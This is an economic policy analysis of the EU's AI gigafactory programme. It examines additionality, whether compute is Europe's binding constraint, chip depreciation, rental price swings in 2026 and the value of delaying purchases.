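Private companies, including the Schwarz Group near Rostock and Brookfield in France, are building or planning data centres in Europe. In July 2026 Sesterce, a start-up from Marseille, announced the building permit for an AI data centre in Alixan, in south-eastern France, according to a photo caption in Haeck (2026), *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*. Projects like these are often scaled back or delayed, but it is hard to believe that nothing would be built without EU money, so the baseline of zero in the top row of the table is not realistic.

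The more serious version of the argument is about who will use the data centres. Zuzanna Warso's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026) cites the Commission's impact assessment for another law, the Cloud and AI Development Act. In it, the Commission expects Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google to account for around 65 per cent of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. Companies that build data centres and rent them out often lease new capacity to these three "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) because such contracts pay back the investment faster. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, found that US investors also finance much of the expansion.

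The 65 per cent is a forecast for data centres of all kinds, including those that store email and run shops' websites. It also counts European customers' demand as their cloud provider's, so when a Dutch hospital or an Italian bank rents computing from Microsoft in Amsterdam, the demand counts as Microsoft's. The figure is therefore weak evidence that Europeans go without compute, though it is better evidence that they get much of it through three American companies. Whether that is a problem is mostly a question about sovereignty.

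One plausible market failure is that European AI start-ups can't sign the long, reliable contracts that data centres need to get bank loans. A start-up that may not exist in five years can't promise to rent thousands of chips for that long. The bank then doesn't lend, and the start-up may never grow large enough to sign such a contract because the data centre isn't built. A public promise to buy compute fits this problem well because it supplies the missing long contract.

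Investors may also have ordinary reasons to stay away. If a site in Europe would lose money because electricity costs more than in the United States, the market is working when investors build elsewhere. A purchase promise would then pay companies to ignore that cost. Lenders may likewise be right to doubt that European firms will rent 100,000 chips.

Even where missing contracts are the obstacle, public buyers would cover only about a quarter to a third of a site, and the consortium has to sell the rest. EuroHPC therefore lets bidders sign up "anchor customers", large clients whose early contracts make the site viable, and these may include hyperscalers. They can run their share of the site with their own services, which may fall outside the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest. A bidder who starts with a few large customers must present a plan, with dates, for bringing in a wider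 range of European ones.

This rule makes it harder to claim that the capacity is additional, because hyperscalers already rent data centres in Europe without EU support. Suppose that public buyers take a third of the seven sites, and hyperscalers take 65 per cent of the rest and would otherwise have rented the same capacity elsewhere in Europe. Then €13 billion of the €30 billion would have been invested anyway, and each additional euro of investment costs the public 59 cents. If hyperscalers take all of the rest, the cost rises to €1, because governments would have paid for their own third and attracted no additional investment.

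One argument for the rule is that a site needs customers from its first day, and an American tenant that pays for two years while European demand grows is better than idle chips. In regions where the grid is full, a hyperscaler might also have had nowhere else in Europe to rent, so its contract would not show that the capacity would have been built anyway. The public promise may have helped to build something new if the hyperscaler's lease ends when European customers arrive, but if the lease runs for the life of the chips, the EU will have helped to finance an ordinary data centre with a publicly funded section.

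Open Future makes a broader criticism, using the economist Daniela Gabor's term "de-risking state". A government that designs its policy around what private investors need in order to invest may lose the ability to decide what they build. In the gigafactories, the public side is a minority customer. It can approve or reject changes of ownership and sensitive contracts with non-EU customers, but the consortium still decides most of what runs on the chips.

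EuroHPC's selection criteria also favour the projects most likely to go ahead without public money. The criteria in the regulation include the consortium's investment commitment and the financial viability of its business model, and bidders can support their case with letters of intent and signed contracts from customers. These are sensible considerations for a five-year contract, but none of the listed criteria covers what the consortium would build if it lost. If a government wants to buy more than the amount that matches the EU's share, state aid rules apply, and those normally require evidence that the aid changes what the recipient does.

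### Deadlines and bids

In December 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said that companies had expressed interest in building gigafactories for more than €230 billion over three to five years. The figure comes from *EU to open call for AI gigafactories in early 2026* (2025), a news report reposted on the Awesome Capital blog. It is over eleven times the private investment that the Commission now hopes for. It is weak evidence that investors need little encouragement, because an expression of interest costs nothing and can open the way to public money, which gave companies good reason to name a large number.

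Binding bids have been slower to arrive. EuroHPC had received none by late October, Economía Digital reported, and two extensions have moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027. When EuroHPC announced the second extension, it also told bidders who had already filed to file again, whatever size of site they wanted.

According to a Europa Press report in El Derecho, EuroHPC also moved the deadline for the large sites from 3 December to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare. It made the change days before the original deadline. Neither part of the tender has closed, so there is no list of bids to judge. The Commission still plans to award contracts in early 2027, which leaves very little time between the deadline and the decision for the medium sites.

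The requirements also changed while bidders were preparing. In mid-November, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels wanted more powerful chips, which pushed consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive models. The EU's payment for phase one is fixed, so if a large site spends more than €1.18 billion on computing infrastructure, the consortium pays everything above that. To ease the supply of chips, the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. If chips are scarcer than money, that help could add more capacity than the purchase promise does.

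Several groups intend to bid. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain back plans for large sites. In the north, Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the AI cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and Skeleton have formed a consortium. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden and run them as one facility. Nscale and Verda already rent out AI computing, so some of this capacity would probably be built anyway. The tender may have influenced where the capacity goes and who shares it more than how much is built.

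A shortage of national money could limit the second phase. According to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026), Spain and Portugal have pledged €200 million for phase one, and Spain has secured another €50 million for phase two. If no other state contributes to phase two, the matching rule would limit the EU's share to €50 million, against a ceiling of €800 million. Governments can raise their pledges later, but for now a lender assessing the Spanish project would see about €100 million of public income from phase two, out of the €1.6 billion the tender allows.

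The projects may be delayed because they aren't viable without public money that governments haven't yet approved, in which case the support is additional. Or investors may doubt the demand, and the promised support may be too small to change their minds. It may only be that a consortium of banks, builders and ministries takes a long time to agree. The programme may also have caused some of the delay. A company that hopes for a public contract has a reason to postpone a project it would otherwise have started, and almost two years will have passed between the announcement in Paris and the first awards. If such a company wins, its data centre will look additional even though the company would have built it sooner without the programme.

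The competition could produce better evidence about whether public money adds compute than any forecast. With five governments behind plans for three large sites, some serious projects will lose. The public money mattered if the losing projects are dropped, but if they are built anyway, at similar size and for similar customers, the winners probably would have been built without it too.

The comparison between winning and losing projects will be rough because there will be few sites and EuroHPC will have picked the winners because they looked stronger. Losing projects may also get help from elsewhere. A government's pledge lapses if no site in its country wins, but EuroHPC JU said before the call that good proposals might go on a reserve list for later funding, which would give those consortia another reason to wait.

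## Whether compute is what holds Europe back

Extra chips help only if a shortage of compute is limiting European AI today. Economists call such a limiting input the binding constraint, and adding more of the other inputs does little until its shortage eases. In European AI the constraint could be compute, but it could also be skilled people, data, electricity or paying customers.

The benefit of extra compute depends on how well one input can replace another. Compute and skilled people are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful, so extra chips add more when there is a good team to use them.

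At one extreme, compute and people work only in fixed proportions:

output = the smaller of compute and people

In this example, one unit of people can keep one unit of compute busy. If Europe has 100 units of compute and 60 of people, output is 60. Doubling compute to 200 leaves output at 60, because nobody is free to use the new machines. If Europe instead has 60 units of compute and 100 of people, doubling compute raises output from 60 to 100, where the number of people limits it.

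A less extreme assumption is that compute and people can partly replace each other:

output = √(compute × people)

With 100 units each of compute and people, output is 100. Doubling compute raises it to 141, and doubling people instead would have the same effect. Both inputs are fully used in this case, but the balance between them still matters. If compute and people cost the same per unit and a government can afford 400 units, 300 of compute and 100 of people give an output of 173, while 200 of each give 200.

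Compute and skilled people can partly replace each other in AI work, though even a very good team needs some chips to train a model. Export controls cut Chinese developers off from the most advanced chips, but they still built very capable models by finding more efficient ways to train them, according to *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), a paper from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and the think tank interface. Good researchers can therefore replace some compute. Compute can also replace some people, now that AI systems write a lot of code.

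### The case for compute

The European Commission justifies gigafactories by arguing that AI factories are large enough only for mid-sized models, and a rough calculation supports this. Sieker calls a model large if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the single calculations that chips perform. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first to pass that mark, in March 2023. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If a training run achieves a third of that, it would take this long with a whole site to itself:

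| Size of training run | JUPITER (24,000 H100-equivalents) | Large gigafactory, first-phase minimum (40,000) | Large gigafactory, full-size minimum (100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 14 days | 9 days | 3.5 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 5 months | 3 months | 5 weeks |
| 10²⁷ operations | 4 years | 2.4 years | 11 months |

JUPITER could train a model of GPT-4's size in two weeks, but only if no one else used it. A model ten times larger would occupy the machine for five months, which no shared scientific facility could accept.

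If compute is what keeps Europe from the frontier, the planned gigafactories will probably be too small to get it there, though they would make it possible to train much larger models than Europe's public machines can now. Sieker reports that the computing needed for leading models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. If that pace held after GPT-4, the leading training runs reached about 10²⁷ operations in 2026, and a finished gigafactory would need almost a year to do one. The first gigafactory chips are unlikely to run before 2028, when leading runs would be larger still at that pace.

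Europe's public capacity is also small in total. *EU Plans for AI (Giga)factories*, a study for the think tank CEPS (Kyosovska and Renda, 2025), cites an estimate of about 57,000 high-end AI chips for the first thirteen AI factories together. Meta alone planned to have the equivalent of nearly 600,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

Few European developers train large models. By October 2025, Sieker counted 36 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. American developers trained 28 of them, Chinese developers six, and the French company Mistral the other two.

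A shortage of compute would produce that result, but so would other shortages. Sieker lists talent and data alongside compute as causes. In 2022, 57 per cent of the world's top AI researchers worked in the United States, compared with 16 per cent in the United Kingdom, France and Germany combined. American developers had more chips, researchers and money, so a count of models can't show which of these made the difference.

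### How much Europe uses the machines it has

If compute is scarce, the existing public machines should be full. EuroHPC has awarded more than 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects in five years, according to its *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025). A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer. The total counts hours awarded, which may differ from hours used, and doesn't show how many applicants received none.

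The access rules for scientists show better signs of pressure. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) warns applicants that parts of some machines may be unavailable "due to high demand". A copy of the call on Granted AI, a website that lists grants, included a notice that Leonardo in Italy and MeluXina in Luxembourg were closed to these applicants for that reason. Scientists may wait up to a month after a cut-off date to get onto a machine, and in 2026 the cut-off dates were mostly about two months apart. A team that just misses one can therefore wait three months for an allocation that lasts six months.

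These queues are weak evidence of how much more compute Europe should buy. Access is free for researchers, start-ups and small firms, and people ask for more of something when it is free. The queues show that some users want more hours, but not that the hours are worth what they cost. To find that out, EuroHPC would need to compare the results of projects just above and just below the cut-off, or charge a small price and see who still applies.

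Companies account for a small part of the use. EuroHPC controls between 35 and 50 per cent of the time on its machines, depending on their size, and the host countries control the rest, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. Up to 30 per cent of EuroHPC's part is for industrial innovation, according to slides from the ADR Association (2025). Companies can therefore get at most 10 to 15 per cent of a machine's time this way.

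In 2024, about 1 per cent of the computing time in the awards EuroHPC JU listed came from its call for AI and data-intensive applications, which the Commission presents as a way in for European AI start-ups. The call accounted for 25 of the 289 awards and 1 million of the 90 million node hours. AI projects may also have won hours under other calls, and the share has probably risen since EuroHPC opened access routes for companies in 2025.

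### Why scientific supercomputers suit companies poorly

A climate scientist requests a block of computing time, waits, runs a few very large simulations and then spends months analysing the results. A company that sells an AI service needs machines around the clock, and needs more as soon as it wins a large customer.

EuroHPC designed its system for scientists. *The European Union's AI Factories* (interface, 2025) describes three ways for companies to get computing time. Beginners can get a small amount within two working days. Through the "fast lane", companies can get up to 50,000 GPU hours (hours on one AI chip) within four working days, for use over at most three months. Larger requests take ten working days, and access lasts up to a year.

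The official waits are short, and the limits on size and duration matter more. An allocation of 50,000 GPU hours over three months is about 23 chips running around the clock. That is enough to adapt an existing model but would cover 0.6 per cent of a 10²⁵-operation training run. When an allocation ends, the company has to apply again, and it can't build a service for paying customers on a machine it may lose in six months. With a private cloud provider, it can pay for more compute when it needs it. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a British company that makes AI video software, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that with these supercomputers "you hit the ceiling quickly".

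Software is another obstacle. Kyosovska and Renda point out that LUMI in Finland uses AMD chips and software, while Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 in Spain use Nvidia's. A developer who moves between the AMD and Nvidia systems has to adapt the code. Large cloud companies run one integrated system, so their customers rarely have this problem.

*HPC for Industry*, from EXCELLERAT, a European project on supercomputing for engineering, lists the reasons small firms don't use supercomputers: many don't know what one could do for them or how to apply, lack the budget, or worry about the security of their data. EuroHPC has set up 33 national centres to help. Before they existed, most member states had no contact point for small firms, according to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025).

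The AI factories were supposed to close the gap, but they are run mostly by research organisations. interface found that eleven of the first thirteen had a university or research institute as a partner. Slightly more than half had a private-sector partner or one that supports companies. Only three offered introductions to investors, and one offered money to test a product idea. interface expects the factories to serve research well and to help companies mainly with building prototypes and adapting existing models.

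Low use by companies is therefore poor evidence that European companies have enough compute, since they may buy it elsewhere. But it strongly suggests that more machines under the same rules would do little for them. A gigafactory could be different because most of its hours will be for sale.

### Whether the machines are where the people are

Kyosovska and Renda tested the Commission's promise that AI factories would bring compute, data and talent together. They ranked European regions by AI publications, patents and investment in start-ups. Only three of the thirteen factories are in the top twenty regions: those near Paris, in Stuttgart and in the Cologne region. Nine of the thirteen are at sites that already had a EuroHPC supercomputer.

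They also counted job advertisements for the most advanced AI skills in 2023 and 2024. In six of the twelve host countries, the factory is in the region with the most such vacancies. One of the six, Luxembourg, has only one region. Of the six regions, only the Paris region and Catalonia had many vacancies by European standards. In Germany, Berlin and the Munich area had more than either region with a factory.

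The study shows that the machines and the employers are often in different places, but it doesn't establish that people are the binding constraint. Vacancies show where employers want specialists, and a region with many vacancies may fill them all within a month. The distance would matter a great deal if people had to work next to the machine, but researchers can train a model on a computer a thousand kilometres away, and American companies also build data centres far from their engineers.

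In a later commentary, *The EU's (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025), CEPS accepts that cheap land and energy are good reasons to choose a site and has "no doubt" that Europe needs more compute. But it argues that a supercomputer won't draw specialists to Kajaani or Poznań, so the Commission should stop promising that it will and make remote access easy. EuroHPC planned to connect its machines through one platform by mid-2026, though differences in their software will remain an obstacle.

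If a shortage of AI experts is what holds Europe back, remote access to compute can't supply more of them. It helps only the experts Europe already has, and companies with large private data centres can outbid public sites for them. Kyosovska and Renda worry that private projects may end up with most of Europe's advanced AI experts unless governments connect those projects to public ones.

### Who would fill a gigafactory

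A site with 100,000 chips also needs customers. Sieker looked at large AI data centres in the United States and Europe and found that operators keep them busy in two ways. Some have an anchor customer, usually a leading AI developer, that takes most or all of the capacity, as OpenAI does at several American sites. Others rent to many clients with smaller needs.

The Commission's stated aim, to train and run frontier models, fits the anchor-customer model. Sieker objects that Europe had only one developer of that kind, Mistral, which already had its own plans. Mistral had agreed with the cloud company Fluidstack to build a large site near Paris. It also announced a $1.2 billion data centre investment in Sweden and raised hundreds of millions of euros for a facility near Paris, according to Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. If the one European company that obviously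 needs a gigafactory is building its own, the shortage that the gigafactories address may be smaller than it looked in early 2025. But Mistral could still rent from a gigafactory, and a European rival might emerge if it could rent 50,000 chips without first raising billions.

Sieker therefore recommends the model with many clients, such as manufacturers, hospitals, start-ups and universities. These clients need help with data, software and training more than they need 100,000 connected chips, so the sites would have to compete on services. Their competitors would include neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, often more cheaply. Several of the leading neoclouds, including Nebius and Nscale, are European.

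Idle chips raise the cost of each hour that customers use. A large site that spends €4 billion on computing infrastructure for 100,000 H100-equivalents and uses it for five years pays about €0.91 per chip-hour if the chips are always busy, before electricity, staff, buildings and interest. If customers use half the hours, the site has to earn €1.83 per hour used to recover the same spending, or €3.04 if they use 30 per cent. A neocloud with busier machines could charge less, and the site would then lose more customers.

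Sieker asked the Commission to require evidence of demand in every bid. The 2026 tender goes partway by letting bidders submit it. The tender also divides the public hours in a way that leans towards the model with many clients, but it keeps the size that only the other model clearly needs.

CEPA goes further and says the EU should spend on raising demand for AI instead. It reports that only 13 per cent of European companies call AI core to their business, compared with 49 per cent in the United States and 83 per cent in China. It argues that if more European companies used AI, European suppliers would grow to serve them. It also attributes Europe's lag to high electricity prices, the cost of using copyrighted data and uncertainty about the AI Act.

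CEPA's figure of 13 per cent of companies calling AI core is hard to reconcile with interface's figure of 13.48 per cent of European businesses using AI at all, unless CEPA's covers a different, probably larger, kind of company. CEPA also compares €3.5 billion a year for the Apply AI Strategy with more than five times as much for gigafactories, but the EU money available now is about €1 billion for each.

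Money spent on raising demand for AI can also end up abroad. A German manufacturer with a subsidy to adopt AI may well spend it on an American model in an American company's cloud. The manufacturer would still become more productive, which may be the larger benefit, but European suppliers would gain little. CEPA's stronger point is that a company with no use for AI won't find one just because a data centre opens 500 kilometres away.

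### Supply that creates its own demand

Defenders of the build-out can reply that demand for compute would grow if large amounts were available at a reasonable price. On this view, few European start-ups ask for 10,000 chips because none could afford them. If they could, new companies would form, researchers who would have left for California would stay, and existing firms would try things they had ruled out.

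In the square-root example, doubling compute raises output by 41 per cent if the number of skilled people stays the same. If the new machines also attract 20 per cent more skilled people, output rises by 55 per cent. If they eventually attract twice as many, output doubles. If compute and people had to be used in fixed proportions and people were in short supply, the whole gain would depend on the machines attracting more people.

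It is plausible that some researchers move for better machines, but for the reply to hold, the new users must also arrive while the chips are still worth using and be unable to get the same thing elsewhere. The second condition is harder to meet, because neoclouds are already expanding fast in the expectation that demand will rise. If demand does rise, the gigafactories will find customers, but many of them could have rented from a neocloud. Otherwise, Europe will have too much capacity, prices will fall and the gigafactories will have to compete for customers. Public supply creates new demand most clearly among users whom private providers don't serve, such as university groups with no budget for cloud services. These groups would probably use more hours immediately, but they don't need seven sites of this size.

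The AI factories are trying to create demand more directly by helping companies with product ideas, model development and business plans. interface doubts that this can work unless companies already see a use for AI, and warns that the factories may offer more and more services to companies that never commit. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, expects demand for compute to grow but considers its path uncertain, and recommends an operating model that can adapt to different levels of demand. The tender's two phases help a little, since a consortium will see who rents the first 40,000 chips before it installs the rest. But the consortium's roadmap to full size is binding, so it has limited freedom to stop if there is no demand.

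Open Future objects to the kind of demand that large sites would create. A data centre with 100,000 connected chips is most valuable for training and running very large general-purpose models. *The AI Gigafactory* (2026), in Internet Policy Review, also describes such models as the programme's target. Once the site exists, its owners need customers with such work, and developers who choose compute-heavy methods benefit most. Contracts for power, land and cooling then fix the choice for years. The EU spreads its money for the use of AI over many sectors, whereas Open Future would pick two or three and plan the infrastructure around them.

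CEPS likewise suggests that Europe should back smaller specialised models, chips that work differently from today's, and research on reliability, instead of copying American companies at a smaller scale. It made this case in December 2025, partly on the grounds that generative AI was still unreliable. Large general models have improved considerably since then, which makes betting against them riskier.

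The objection about steering doesn't depend on that bet. A hospital network may need a modest model that runs on its own servers and a legal way to share patient data, and a site built for the largest models provides neither. But an operator can split a large site's 100,000 chips among a thousand small projects, while nobody can easily join a thousand small clusters into one large site. This flexibility is expensive because the site needs fast networks to connect its chips, and those networks add nothing for a customer who needs only eight chips.

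## Timing: chips that age quickly and the value of waiting

Even if Europe needs more compute, it may not need to buy the chips this year. Chips lose most of their value within a few years, and a euro spent on them next year will probably buy more computing than a euro spent today. But waiting would mean losing a year of using the machines, and the price of computing rose for much of 2026.

### How long each kind of spending lasts

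The parts of a computing centre age at very different rates. At Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France, operators run the chips hard for five to six years and then move them to lighter work for several more, according to Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*. The cooling system is expected to last 20 years and the power equipment 25. The building is more than 50 years old.

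Private companies make similar assumptions about chips. Fortune (2026) reports that the largest American cloud companies write them off over five or six years, compared with 40 to 45 years for steel mills and railway tracks. Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years, which cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *AI’s Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026). Amazon, however, shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology in a filing quoted in Clapham's *Amazon’s AI Reality Check* (2025).

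In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University's technology policy centre says he thinks even five years is too long. He puts the useful life at one to three years, because chips wear out and newer ones are so much better. Part of the disagreement is about what "useful" means. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, measured the time from a chip's release to the last time a developer used it to train one of the ten largest models. For recent chips the median was 3.9 years. After that, chips are used for other work, at a much lower price. By March 2026 an A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, sold second-hand for about $1,900, 84 per cent below its original price, according to *DumpsterCluster* (2026).

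| Spending | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in heavy use | 3 to 6 years | Newer chips do more per euro and per watt |
| Cooling and power equipment | 20 to 25 years | Wear |
| Buildings and grid connections | Several decades | Closure of the site |
| Companies' research and development | Loses 10 to 40 per cent of its value a year | Newer findings and products |
| A researcher trained by age 30 | About 35 working years, with retraining | Retirement, emigration or a change of career |
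| Standards bodies and regulators | As long as someone pays the salaries | Budget cuts |

The depreciation rates for research are the ones US statisticians use, as cited in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). They cover business research, and a basic discovery may stay useful for much longer. But some industrial research loses value about as fast as hardware, so it is too simple to say that chips age quickly and knowledge lasts.

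The EU calculates its contribution to a gigafactory based on the computing infrastructure, which is the part that ages fastest. After five years of payments, the consortium still has the building and the grid connection, while the public buyers have whatever their users produced with the computing time.

### What a usable year of chips costs

Chips bought for €1 billion cost €333 million a year if they last three years and €200 million a year if they last five. With interest at 3 per cent, the figures are €354 million and €218 million.

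A chip is worth less in its fifth year than in its first because newer chips deliver more computing performance for the same money. Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought by an average dollar of AI chip spending has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, after inflation, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 per cent. The longer-run trend is slower, at about 32 per cent a year, or a doubling roughly every 2.5 years. The increase per euro would differ only because of changes in the exchange rate.

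If computing per euro rises by 49 per cent each year, the same computing costs 33 per cent less a year later. A chip's second year of work is then worth 67 per cent of its first, the third 45 per cent, the fourth 30 per cent and the fifth 20 per cent. Its total work is worth 2.1 times the first year's over three years, and 2.6 times over five.

| Useful life | Cost per calendar year | Cost per year of work at first-year value |
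|---|---|---|
| Three years | €333 million | €471 million |
| Five years | €200 million | €381 million |

Measured this way, assuming that chips last three years instead of five raises the cost by 24 per cent rather than 67 per cent, so the accounting dispute matters less. The first year matters much more, because it brings 38 per cent of the five-year value. If public authorities take a year to find users for their computing hours, they waste that 38 per cent, rather than the fifth they would lose if the value were spread evenly.

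A fixed hourly price has the same effect. EuroHPC JU planned to spread payments over five years because that is the typical period for writing off this equipment. A fair level price over that period would be about half the market price in the first year and 2.6 times the market price in the fifth. Public buyers who start slowly would therefore do more of their computing in the years when they pay above the market price.

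### Rental prices in 2026

All this assumes that old chips lose value steadily, but in 2026 they didn't. Kshirsagar had good evidence for steady decline in December 2025. He noted in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) that the hourly rent of an H100 had fallen from more than $8 to about $2.10, so owners were earning little more than their running costs. He expected newer chips, which do more work per watt, to make the H100 uneconomic in any data centre short of power.

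Then demand exceeded supply. A June report from the Chinese financial news outlet 中财网, *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), summarises a research note that put the rent of Nvidia's newer B200 at $5.10 an hour, up from $2.63. One-year contracts for an H100 had risen from $1.70 to $2.35, all on-demand capacity had sold out, and buyers of 1,000 chips faced a wait of 12 to 15 months. Companies that couldn't get the newest chips were renting four-year-old ones. On 7 September the H100 reached $3.28 on Ornn, a trading platform for computing time, up 22 per cent in a month, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*.

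By the end of November the market had turned again, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's best chips had dropped by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which relayed the report. The report blamed new US export controls that left more chips on the American market, higher financing costs, and delays in building data centres. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had cut its rents for small clusters, said prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising.

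These figures come from different sources and don't form one series. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). That gap is larger than the widely reported rise in September. Even so, rents for the H100, which was released in 2022, were broadly higher in the autumn of 2026 than at the end of 2025.

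Scarcity therefore favours the longer accounting lives, at least for now. Short lives are also less worrying if a data centre recovers its cost quickly, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that revenues and profits from a new one typically exceed the initial outlay after only a few quarters. A European gigafactory can't count on that. If customers used half the available chip-hours, the €4 billion site from the earlier example would need to earn €3.04 per chip-hour used to recover its spending in three years, which is more than an H100 earned in October.

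### When waiting a year pays

A government that waits a year gets more computing for its money and loses some of what it would have achieved in the meantime. Let V be the total benefit of the chips over their life if the government buys them today, g the yearly gain in computing per euro, r the discount rate, and D the benefit that the delay destroys. Waiting is worthwhile when

V × ((1 + g) / (1 + r) − 1) > D

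D includes only work that never happens, for example because a start-up moves abroad or a doctoral student finishes before the machine arrives. It excludes projects that merely start a year later, because the discount rate covers them.

Suppose €1 billion of chips brings €300 million of benefit a year for five years, and the discount rate is 3 per cent above inflation.

| Change in computing per euro during the year | Gain from waiting |
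|---|---|
| +91 per cent, as between purchases in 2024 and 2025 | €1,282 million |
| +49 per cent, the average since 2023 | €670 million |
| +6 per cent, the pace from 2023 to mid-2024 | €44 million |
| −17 per cent, if chip prices rise by a fifth | −€286 million |
| −48 per cent, if rents rise as they did for the B200 | −€749 million |

In the first two rows, waiting is the better choice even if the delay destroys everything the chips would have done in their first year. In the third, even a small loss makes buying now better. In the last two, the government should buy now whatever D is. The average of 49 per cent hides these differences because the gains come in jumps, when a new generation of chips takes over the market. Waiting is most worthwhile just before such a jump and least worthwhile during a shortage.

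The gain from waiting is also smaller than it looks, because 49 per cent more computing rarely brings 49 per cent more benefit. If output is the square root of compute times people, as in the earlier example, it brings 22 per cent more when the number of people stays the same. The gain then falls from €670 million to €278 million, slightly less than one year's benefit, so the decision is close. The government could instead buy the same computing a year later for €671 million and spend the other €329 million on something else.

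If chips keep improving at the same rate and D stays constant, a government that applies the rule every year will never buy anything. But D grows as the wait gets longer, because teams break up and companies sign contracts elsewhere. D also differs between users. A climate scientist whose question will still be open next year loses little by waiting. A company that wants to compete with the leading AI developers loses almost everything, because their largest training runs have been growing much faster than 49 per cent a year. Governments also postpone machines simply to save money, as Britain did with a supercomputer in Edinburgh that it shelved in 2024 and revived in 2025.

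When chips take 15 months to arrive, a government that orders now can still get most of the gain from waiting if the contract lets it take the newest model on delivery. But a site that gives up its place in the queue for a grid connection may wait years for another. On the square-root assumption, a three-year delay would gain about €1 billion. If the intended users had gone elsewhere by then, the delay would destroy the whole €1.5 billion.

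### Ways of keeping the choice open

Being able to decide later, when more is known, has a value that economists call option value. Suppose the EU could commit €800 million now to the second phase of a large site. The phase would bring €1.4 billion of benefit if demand is strong and €400 million if it is weak, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Committing now has an expected gain of €100 million. If the EU waits and pays only if demand proves strong, the expected gain is €300 million. The option to wait is worth the difference, €200 million, so the EU should wait unless the delay costs more than that.

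The gigafactory tender works somewhat like this, because most of the EU's money for the second phase depends on a budget that nobody has adopted. But the EU's freedom makes investors uncertain, and a bank won't lend against money that may never come. The consortium has much less freedom because it is bound by its roadmap, and EuroHPC warned in its guidance before the call of penalties for failing to finish. A review of demand before the second phase, with the right to build less, would give both sides some of the option's value.

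Renting gives buyers the most choice but also the most price risk. Ten thousand B200 chips running all year would cost $230 million at $2.63 an hour and $591 million at the $6.75 that Ornn recorded in September. A long contract removes that risk but can lock in a bad price. The chief executive of Featherless AI said his company had just signed three- to five-year contracts at 20 per cent below October's average rent. A customer who signed at that average would be paying about 25 per cent more.

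Buying access time, as the EU plans to, falls between renting and owning. Public buyers don't have to sell old chips, but they can't leave after two years if something better appears. They could reduce that risk by linking the hourly price to a rental index, or by requiring the operator to replace the chips halfway through the contract.

Securing land and power first and ordering the chips last gives the best protection against ageing. Leading chips do about 40 per cent more computing per watt each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. At that rate, the 120 megawatts reserved for a medium gigafactory would support 2.7 times as much computing with chips bought three years later, without a new connection. Power was one of the scarcer inputs by late 2026, when construction delays were helping to push chip rents down. Others need those connections too, so a reservation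 should expire if nothing gets built.

### What rapid progress does to the plan

AI models need compute for training and again each time someone uses them, which is called inference. Compute use is shifting towards inference, partly because AI agents work through long tasks in many steps. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, and the chips on sale had become about 77 per cent better at it relative to their raw speed. Waiting a year may therefore bring a larger gain for this work than for computing as a whole.

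Techzine argued that the EU had designed the gigafactory plan around training just as inference was taking over. That criticism is weaker since the tender came out, because EuroHPC JU now asks for sites that can handle everything from development to large-scale inference, and its scoring rewards the latest chips. The size of the sites still suits training better, though. Inference also keeps older chips useful. The H100s that companies rented in September were suitable for running models and training small ones, so a shortage of new chips raised their price.

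Better methods can reduce the need for chips. Developers have learned to use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and each halving roughly doubles the work a chip can do. The total gain is four- to eightfold, though Epoch AI thinks most of it has already happened. So far such gains haven't reduced total demand. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, because cheaper computing made more uses worthwhile. But a single hospital or ministry may need less computing than it expected, which is a good reason not to sign a five-year contract.

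Faster progress also increases the losses from delay, because an office or company that can't use AI models gives up more each year as they become able to do more work. Early users also learn things that late ones have to catch up on. This is a strong argument for getting access to compute now, but a weaker one for building a fixed stock of chips, since those who need compute can rent it or buy hours on existing machines.

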